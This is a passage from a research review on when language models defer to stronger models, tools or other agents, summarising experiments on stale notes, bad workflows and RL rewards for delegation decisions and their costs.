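The models discounted their initial beliefs more when a suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user. They kept 0% to 44% of their initial log-odds after a tool's output, compared with 30% to 85% after a user's statement. All nine models also adopted wrong answers more often when the prompt attributed those answers to a tool. This matters for consulting because a stronger model's advice often reaches the weaker one as the result of a tool call.

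These habits can hurt capable models most. On problems that the models almost never solved, showing them a wrong answer close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it brought them closer to the solution. The same kind of wrong answer cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved, and to 40.8% on problems they always solved.

Models also accepted their own typical mistakes more readily than other wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer to a problem 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for similar wrong answers it did not tend to produce. A stronger model from the same family probably shares some of the weaker one's typical mistakes, and the weaker model is least likely to catch those.

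### Stale notes from another agent

An agent that hands part of a task to a second agent often passes on its whole working record, including conclusions it has since corrected. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested whether the second agent follows these outdated conclusions when the evidence it can see shows they are wrong.

In one example, the evidence lists spending of $40 and $30 on groceries and $50, $25 and $40 on dining, so dining is the larger total. A stale note, written before the later dining entries, lists groceries as the larger total. The second agent can always recompute the answer from the list. The researchers gave Qwen3 models the evidence alone, with one current note and up to 32 copies of a stale one, or with only stale notes.

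| Model | Accuracy from the evidence alone | With one current note and 32 stale ones | Chose the stale answer when given only stale notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 53% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 47% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 97% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | – |

When the models had both stale notes and a current one, only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did significantly worse than it did alone. The smallest model lost about as much from the stale notes as it gained from the current one. The three largest did better than they did alone because they identified and used the current note.

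The last column shows that the models did not recompute the answer. When the only notes were stale, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 6%, although it could have added up the figures and usually did so correctly when it had no notes. It had seemed to resist bad notes because it could choose the better of two notes.

Following a stale note was a poor decision for a model that gets 85% of these questions right unaided. Two features of the test partly excuse it. The models answered without reasoning, in 40 tokens or fewer, which left little room for addition, and the stale notes came last in the prompt, where a reader would expect the latest conclusion. When the researchers moved the notes to the start, the 1.7-billion-parameter model no longer lost accuracy. Reasoning did not help that model on a smaller set of questions, where it lost 17 points with reasoning and 15 without.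 The researchers did not try reasoning on the larger models.

The models' unaided accuracy does not fully explain which models the notes harmed. Making a counting task harder lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's unaided accuracy to 71%, but it still gained 27 points from the mixed notes. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 70% on an easier version, lost 12. When the first agent wrote the notes itself, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 43 points, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss.

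Llama models followed a similar pattern on the counting task. The 8-billion-parameter model lost no significant accuracy at any difficulty level, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 3 points at the easiest level, and the 1-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at several levels. But on a harder task, adding up totals, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 14 points. A model that resists bad notes on one task may follow them on another where checking them takes more effort.

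### How reward training could teach a model to follow

Guo and colleagues propose one way that RL could produce a steady pull towards suggested answers. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's probabilities move away from those it had before training. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, multiplied by a weight *β*. If training gives a reward *R* whenever the model chooses the hinted answer, the best policy adds exactly *R*/*β* to that answer's log-odds, compared with the original model given the same hint. With *R* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, it adds 1.67 on every question.

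The measured effect of a hint is a different comparison, between the trained model with the hint and the same trained model without it. Training can change both, so the effect is

*A* + *B* − *C*.

*A* is how far the hint moved the original model, *B* is how much training raised the answer's log-odds with the hint, and *C* is how much training raised them without it. If *A* is 0.5, *B* is 1.67 and *C* is 0.4, the hint shifts the trained model by *A* + *B* − *C* = 1.77.

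The researchers had no checkpoints from the training of Qwen or Gemma, so they tested the idea on a very small transformer that answered 800 artificial questions with four options each. One source of hints carried no information, and the other was right about 47.5% of the time. In one version, the model first learned to ignore the useless source and give the other its proper weight. The researchers then rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint. After 5,000 updates, the useless source substantially influenced the model's answers, though less than the informative one did.

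The model's answers to questions without hints also drifted, even though this stage of training included only questions with hints. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so changing one disturbs the other. This drift explains much of why both sources easily swayed the model on the same questions. The correlation between the two sources' effects was about 0.80, and it fell to 0.32 when the researchers removed the drift.

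This mechanism is possible, but Guo and colleagues do not claim it produced the behaviour of the models they tested. They chose the 5,000-update checkpoint because its curves looked like those of the language models, so the resemblance is weak evidence. The training also rewarded obedience itself, whereas a right-or-wrong reward reinforces following a hint only when the hint is right.

A right-or-wrong reward could still have much the same result if the source is nearly always right during training. If the source is right 98% of the time, a model that copies every reply gets an average reward of 0.98 and has very little to gain from learning to spot the wrong 2%. The model needs to encounter bad advice in training to learn when to overrule it.

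### Training on bad guidance

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, trained models in this way, using workflows (lists of steps for completing a task) as the guidance. A good workflow describes a sound strategy, while a bad one describes a strategy that is plausible but mistaken. Before training, they tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 with both kinds of workflow on four kinds of task. Good workflows raised the score in eight of the 12 combinations of model and task, and bad ones lowered it in all 12. On mathematics, a bad workflow lowered Gemini's score from 76.7% to 33.3%.

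The bad workflows looked plausible, so starting to follow one was not necessarily a mistake, but sticking with one that wasn't working was. The models did worse in 10 of the 12 combinations when good guidance turned bad than when it stopped.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics in two stages, using only bad workflows. SFT first trained the model to produce a correct solution despite the workflow. RL then rewarded it for right answers, whether or not it followed the workflow. The table gives its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2026.

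| Stage | No workflow | Good workflow | Bad workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| After SFT | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| After SFT and RL | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

SFT taught the model to override both good and bad guidance. The loss from a bad workflow shrank from 20.0 to 6.7 points, but a good workflow now lowered accuracy by 3.3 points instead of raising it. After RL, a good workflow raised accuracy by 6.7 points. This is the most direct evidence that RL can restore useful reliance on guidance. After both stages, the model did better than the original with bad workflows and no worse with good ones.

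The evidence that RL itself made the model more selective is weaker. The loss from bad workflows grew again, from 6.7 to 16.7 points. After RL, the model solved three more problems with good workflows and three fewer with bad ones, so a user who received equal numbers of each would have seen no overall difference. Oddly, the model got worse with bad workflows, the only kind it was given in training. With so few problems, chance could account for much of this. A second RL run with a different reward moved the scores in the same directions, to 80.0% with good workflows and 60.0% with bad ones.

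RL looks better on workflows that started well and then went wrong. Averaged over three switching points, accuracy on these workflows was 66.7% before training, 70.0% after SFT and 74.4% after RL. If training had made the model more willing to follow guidance in general, its accuracy here would probably not have improved.

In a larger test of Qwen3.5-9B on 500 online shopping tasks, SFT caused nearly all of the change in how much workflows affected results. After SFT, the loss from bad workflows fell from 9.8 points to 0.6, and the gain from good ones fell from 10.4 to 2.8. RL then changed neither by more than a point.

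Wang and colleagues also let four copies of the mathematics model exchange answers, which is closer to taking advice from another model. Over 150 episodes, messages from the other copies led the original model to correct two wrong answers and abandon two right ones. After SFT, the model corrected 11 and abandoned one, and after subsequent RL, it corrected five and abandoned three. RL again made the model less selective than it was after SFT. The researchers never applied RL without SFT first, so the effect of RL on a model that still trusts its guidance is unknown.

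## Which changes produce better decisions about when to defer?

Rewarding a model for choosing correctly between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger model improves those choices, usually without reducing the model's own ability. Penalizing each call to the stronger model also helps, but if the penalty exceeds the call's real cost, the model forgoes some help that would have been worth that cost. Most models in these experiments started out asking for help too rarely or on the wrong problems, so there is less evidence on how to correct a model that asks too often.

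Each change corrects a different fault. Withdrawing help gradually, as in EAPO, protects the model's own skill. Rewarding good decisions about when to defer teaches the model which problems it can solve, and penalizing each request for help corrects for training in which requests carried no penalty. In long tasks, assigning credit to individual steps can show which calls to the stronger model were useful. An explicit rule for when to defer replaces whatever threshold the model has learned.

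### Rewarding the choice to solve or delegate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a problem or delegate it. Before training, the models deferred too little. On a set of 490 maths problems, every model they tested, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more than it could answer correctly in one attempt. The Qwen3 models chose to solve almost all of them.

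To create training labels, the researchers had each model attempt every problem five times. They labelled a maths problem "solve" if the model got it right at least once. Multiple-choice science problems needed at least three right answers, because guesses are often correct. They then trained each model with GRPO. The model wrote a short analysis followed by its decision, and earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. It never attempted the problem during this training.

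When a model always chooses to solve, many GRPO groups have identical rewards and provide no learning signal, so the model can get locked into solving instead of deferring. The researchers therefore sampled 16 decisions per problem and began training with a warm-up on the problems where the model had made both choices. Qwen3-4B made both choices on only 183 of 2,260 maths problems. Without the warm-up, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems after training, compared with 426 with it. The OLMo2 models varied their decisions enough to skip the warm-up.

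The table compares RL with the best of three kinds of SFT on the same labels. The measure, macro F1, averages a score for "solve" decisions and a score for "delegate" decisions, so a model cannot do well by always making one choice. A perfect score is 1. The researchers tested each trained model against labels from five new attempts, in case training had changed what it could solve.

| Model | Maths: untrained | Best SFT | RL | Science: untrained | Best SFT | RL |
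|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

RL clearly did better for the smaller models in maths, but its lead shrank or vanished for the larger Qwen3 models. The methods differed much more in how much skill the models retained. After RL, the models kept about 100% of their original accuracy on average. After SFT on bare labels, they kept about a third of it in maths and a fifth in science, and after SFT on labels with written reasons, they kept between 83% and 91%. Gentler forms of SFT preserved more skill but still produced worse decisions than RL. In a separate maths comparison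 on the two smallest Qwen3 models, RL scored 0.84 and 0.85, and no alternative scored above 0.75.

So RL can make a model delegate more without making it worse at solving problems. But the training was short and included no problem-solving practice that delegation could displace, so it could not produce the kind of lock-in where a model hands over problems it would otherwise have learned to solve.

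The models also learned something about their own abilities, beyond which problems are hard in general. On 722 programming problems, a trained model's decisions correlated with its own success rate after the researchers controlled for another model's success rate, with partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32. When they instead controlled for the trained model's own success rate, the correlations with the other model's success rate were only 0.04 to 0.09.

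Qwen3-4B declined some maths problems and passed them to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Together they got 80% right, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 86% for the large one alone. The small model passed on only 73 of the 490 problems, and passing on the same number at random gave 72%. Each decision took about 150 tokens. By these figures, the pair is the best of the three options if the minimum gain that justifies a call to the large model is between about 0.07 and 0.74 right answers. If the minimum is lower, sending everything to the large model is better.

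The maths labels set a threshold that is too low for most products. A model with success rate *p* gets at least one of five attempts right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which passes one half when *p* is about 13%. The reward therefore trains the model to keep problems it would usually get wrong. With a helper that is right 86% of the time, keeping a problem with a 20% chance of success makes sense only if avoiding a call is worth more than 0.66 of a right answer. The science labels put the threshold at 50%. Yang and colleagues meant the labels to describe what a model can do, and treat the cost of delegation as a separate training problem with its own reward. Their method also worked with stricter maths labels, scoring 0.83 when "solve" required three right answers.

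### Charging for help

In *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a small model (Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-1.7B) can have a stronger one (Qwen3-8B) write part of its answer. The small model writes a command that specifies a number of tokens, the stronger model continues the text for that many tokens, and the small model then resumes. The simpler of the two rewards gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts the share of the response that the stronger model wrote.

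The other reward also depends on how the rest of the GRPO group did on the question:

- If any attempt succeeded without help, each unaided success earns 1.5 points.
- If only attempts with help succeeded, each attempt that didn't ask loses 1 point.
- If every attempt failed, attempts that asked earn the share of tokens that the stronger model wrote.

With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 49.5% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.1% after ordinary GRPO and 54.1% for Qwen3-8B. The stronger model wrote 1.07% of the tokens, but the small model could have asked for help on a much larger share of the questions.

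At that level of use, the deduction for tokens is only about 0.01 points, so most of the restraint must come from the bonus. Suppose help leads to a right answer 90% of the time, with 0.01 deducted from the reward. In groups with an unaided success, working alone earns more on average when 1.5*p* > 0.90 × 0.99, where *p* is the success rate without help. The threshold is therefore about 59%, compared with 89% if there were no bonus. When Huang and colleagues removed the bonus and kept the deduction, the stronger model's share of tokens rose to 4.10% while accuracy stayed at 49.3%. The extra help had almost no benefit, so this is good evidence that a reward can remove needless calls.

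Removing the reward for asking for help on questions where every attempt failed lowered average accuracy to 47.6% and the stronger model's share of tokens to 0.65%. Help made no difference on those questions, but the reward probably kept the small model asking for it, which was useful on other questions. The researchers had also removed training questions that Qwen3-8B usually got wrong, which limited how often the model could earn rewards for calls that didn't help.

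They then blocked all calls to see what the small model could do alone. After training with the simpler reward, Qwen3-1.7B scored 61.1% on the four easier benchmarks and 13.1% on two AIME competitions, compared with 59.5% and 13.2% after ordinary GRPO. With the group-based reward, it scored 60.3% and 11.9%. Training with help therefore did little or no damage to unaided skill when the reward penalized asking for it. The comparison is slightly uneven because ordinary GRPO also used questions that the researchers had removed for the other runs.

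### Limiting the length of advice

A penalty per call doesn't account for some replies using far more tokens than others. *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to consult a larger Qwen model within a token budget. The smaller model could ask one question per problem, and the larger model saw only that question.

The untrained models the researchers tested often asked for help more on easy problems than on hard ones, and many of their questions left out essential information. One problem stated that a pen cost $2, and the model asked the advisor, who couldn't see the problem, how much the pen cost. Making a model ask more often would not improve its questions, so the researchers trained models separately on whether to ask and how to write the question.

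In the first stage, the small model tried each problem 16 times alone. If it succeeded 12 times or fewer, the correct decision was to ask the stronger model. The small model then earned a reward for making the correct decision. This is similar to the method of Yang and colleagues, but with a threshold of 75%.

In the second stage, a separate model learned to write the questions. It received a reward only if the question was complete, the reply stayed within a token limit and the small model's final answer was right. The researchers trained one question writer for each of six limits, from 512 to 16,384 tokens. With a small limit, the questions tended to cover part of a problem, and with a large one they more often covered the whole task.

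In the last stage, the small model trained with the full system. Rewarding only right answers could have encouraged needless calls, so the text before a call earned 1 point for correctly deciding whether to call and 0.2 for a right final answer. Text after the call earned a reward only for a right answer. In maths, this stage cut calls by 35% to 40% on the easiest problems and by about 3% on the hardest, with almost no change in accuracy. In programming, it mainly improved accuracy, probably because the model still had to turn the stronger model's advice into working code.

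After the first stage, the model asked for help on about 20% of MATH500 problems and 85% of AIME problems. The whole system was usually more accurate for the number of tokens it used than other ways of combining the two models. When Kim and colleagues counted calls instead of tokens, it had no consistent advantage. The method therefore suits developers who pay by the token, and is less useful if the main drawback of a call is the wait.

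The reward in this system penalizes asking only indirectly, through the 75% threshold and the token limits, both of which the developer has to choose. The threshold also does not account for the advisor's accuracy, so the model learns to ask about problems that neither model can solve.

### Over-reliance despite a price

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Seek Help*, make the clearest claim that RL made models doubt themselves. They trained two Qwen3 and two Llama models on factual questions, with Qwen3-235B as the helper. A right answer earned 1 point, and the models lost points for making vague requests, revealing a user's private information and calling the helper. The penalty for calling the helper grew with the number of calls, except on questions the model could answer alone, where any call brought the full penalty.

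The more capable small models asked for help somewhat less often. Qwen3-8B made about 0.85 calls per question, Qwen3-4B about 0.89 and Llama-3.2-3B about 0.99. These differences are small and follow from ability, since the models answered 25.8%, 21.0% and 17.7% of questions correctly without help, respectively. Both Qwen3 models also asked much less often on questions they could answer (57.5% less for the 4B model and 50.7% less for the 8B model), which is better evidence of good decisions.

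The Llama models asked for help more often than the Qwen3 models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "under-confidence induced during RL training", which made the Llama models less likely to attempt questions they could have answered. They suggest that the models then learned to rely too much on the helper.

They infer this from the calls and report no measurements of confidence before and after training. Lower ability cannot fully explain the Llama models' behaviour, because Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.4% of questions alone, more than Qwen3-4B. But lock-in could produce the same result without a change in confidence. If the Llama models made more calls from the start, they would have had few chances to learn that answering alone avoided the penalty. The Qwen3 models also had built-in reasoning that the Llama models lacked, which may have helped them identify easy questions. Measuring confidence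 at several points in training, and making the models answer some questions alone, could separate these explanations.

The Llama models were also weak at this task, so most of their calls were probably justified. With help, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 38.9%. It could have over-relied on help only for the quarter or so of questions it could already answer. The result still suggests that a penalty for needless calls may not be enough to prevent them.

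A larger call penalty can make a model defer too little. With a penalty weight of 0.8, Qwen3-4B made 0.43 fewer calls per question than with no penalty, but its accuracy fell by 3.3 points. It therefore lost about 0.08 of a right answer for each call it avoided, so the penalty is too large if avoiding a call is worth only 0.02 of a right answer.

Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model, had the opposite problem and almost stopped asking for help. It rarely produced a request in the correct format, so it got little reward for asking. It ended up about as accurate as it was without help. Zeng and colleagues recommend training such models on supervised examples before RL, and RelayLLM's training starts this way.

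### Crediting individual steps

In a long task, a reward for the final result doesn't show which calls helped. The small model in *EdgeWise*, Qwen3.5-9B, decides before each step whether to hand that step to a stronger model. A failed task earns 0. A successful one with *C* calls earns

1 + 1/(1 + 0.1*C*).

The first call lowers this reward by about 0.09 and the tenth by less than 0.03, so the reward discourages extra calls least when the model is already making many. The reduction is also the same whether a call fixes a difficult bug or lists the files in a folder.

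The researchers therefore added a second training signal. GPT-5.4-mini read each completed attempt and judged every decision to delegate or continue. Good calls raised the advantage of the tokens that encoded the decision, while needless calls and missed opportunities lowered it. Because those tokens are a tiny part of a long attempt, the researchers scaled up this signal in proportion to the attempt's length. The scaling addresses the same dilution that made the model learn the mode token poorly in *Thinkless*.

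To test the addition, they trained another version with the same reward but without the signal for individual steps. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with GPT-5.5 as the stronger model.

| | Ordinary GRPO | With credit for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| Calls per task | 8.97 | 5.80 |
| Share of calls for writing or editing | 29% | 43% |
| Total cost of calls | $55.05 | $56.96 |

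The model solved six more of the 89 tasks with about a third fewer calls to GPT-5.5. The total cost didn't fall, because the remaining calls were for harder steps, on which GPT-5.5 wrote more. Six tasks is a small improvement, so the experiment needs repeating.

The comparison also changes more than how precisely training assigns credit, because the new signal adds the judgment of another capable model. That judgment could have helped even as part of a single reward for the whole task. The criteria for that judgment came from an analysis of attempts on Terminal-Bench and SWE-ReBench, the two benchmarks in the main tests. The analysis found that successful attempts used the stronger model more for writing and editing, so the criteria may work less well on other kinds of task.

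A developer can get some of the benefit without training the small model. When GPT-5.4-mini made each decision about whether to defer during the task, the pair also solved 71.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks, for $59.16. On SWE-ReBench, this version solved 55.5% of tasks and the trained model solved 58.2%. Training takes a lot of compute (175 steps on 40 GPUs), but it removes the need for a separate judge when the pair is running.

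### An explicit stopping rule

A developer can also replace a learned habit with the expected-score rule, as You and colleagues did with their outside program. In Shaikh's version for tasks with several steps, Bayes' rule updates the probability of success as evidence arrives, and the model defers when that probability is low enough.

A model can earn more by running a test before deciding whether to hand over a task. Suppose it has a 70% chance of finishing the task alone, and handing over earns 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 on average. The test passes half the time. The model's chance of success rises to 95% after a pass and falls to 45% after a failure. If it finishes alone after a pass and hands over after a failure, it earns 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85 on average, which is 0.10 more than handing over immediately, before subtracting the small penalty for running the test.

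This gain depends on calibration. If the model is overconfident and still estimates its chance of success at 80% after a failed test, it always finishes alone and earns 0.70, less than it would by handing over at once. If it is underconfident and estimates its chance at 70% after a pass, it always hands over and earns 0.75, so the test was wasted.

Small errors in confidence do little harm. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and confidence is wrong by a constant amount *b*. The rule gives the wrong decision on a share *b* of questions, as long as the shifted threshold stays between 0 and 1. Each wrong decision loses *b*/2 on average, so the average loss is *b*²/2 per question. For an error of ten percentage points, that is only 0.005.

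Confidence after RL with right-or-wrong rewards is often much worse than that. A model that reports near-certainty on every question, as Damani and colleagues' model did on HotpotQA, would never defer. With a threshold of 0.75 and the same even spread of success rates, it would lose 0.75²/2, or about 0.28 per question. A developer with such a model should first fix the confidence estimate or use measured success rates instead, as one version of You and colleagues' program did.

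The deferral rule needs estimates of the model's success rate, the helper's accuracy and the cost of a call. A developer can estimate the success rate by having the model attempt tasks repeatedly, but this uses computation, and there may be few comparable cases for long tasks. If a decision is bad, the developer can see which estimate caused it and change that estimate without retraining the model.

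### A new stronger model or a new price

Developers often replace the stronger model, and several of the trained policies still worked after the change. *EdgeWise* used Kimi-K3 as the stronger model in training and GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 in testing. On SWE-ReBench, the trained model paired with GPT-5.5 solved 58.2% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.5 alone, at about half the cost. Paired with Opus, it solved 57.3%, compared with 60.0% for Opus alone, at 37% of the cost.

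When Zeng and colleagues replaced the helper, Qwen3-235B, with the stronger Qwen3-Max, accuracy rose by about three points for both Qwen3 models that called it, but the number of calls hardly changed. Under the expected-score rule, a model should consult a more accurate helper more often, but these models gained only from the better replies. The models that Yang and colleagues trained have the same limit because their training labels depend only on what the small model can solve.

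A stronger helper can lower accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' system, accuracy peaked with Qwen3-8B, the helper used in training, and fell slightly with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. They attribute this to differences in how the two helpers write, which matter more when one model continues the other's text. Kim and colleagues found that their small model generally kept its gains with unfamiliar advisors, but with advisors that reason at length, it did much worse if the system withheld their unfinished reasoning.

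Changing the small model can also lead to worse decisions about when to defer. When Yang and colleagues used decisions trained for Qwen3-8B to control the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the share of problems the 1.7B model kept was 11 points above the share it could solve. With decisions trained for the 1.7B model itself, the gap was 0.3 points. A developer who updates a model may therefore need to retrain these decisions, even if the helper stays the same.

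There is less evidence about whether models can adapt to new prices. Kim and colleagues recalculated their results with output tokens costing between 1 and 16 times as much as input tokens, and their system still compared well with the alternatives. But the model's decisions were the same at every price, so this doesn't show that it can respond to a price. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. The external judge in *EdgeWise* can produce a score instead of a yes or no, so the developer can adjust the threshold as prices change.

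A model can learn to use a price stated in the prompt if its training includes different prices. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned an escalation model that did this almost perfectly when its own accuracy was available to it, and fine-tuning by You and colleagues partly achieved it. ToolOrchestra also varied prices and helpers during RL.

For a policy that can't adjust, the formula for errors in confidence gives a rough estimate of the loss, because using the wrong cost for a call shifts the threshold in the same way. If the cost falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the model keeps its old threshold, it loses about 0.02 per question by asking too rarely. If the helper's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and the model ignores the change, it loses about 0.001. A developer can usually swap in a slightly better helper without retraining, but should reconsider the policy after a large change in cost.
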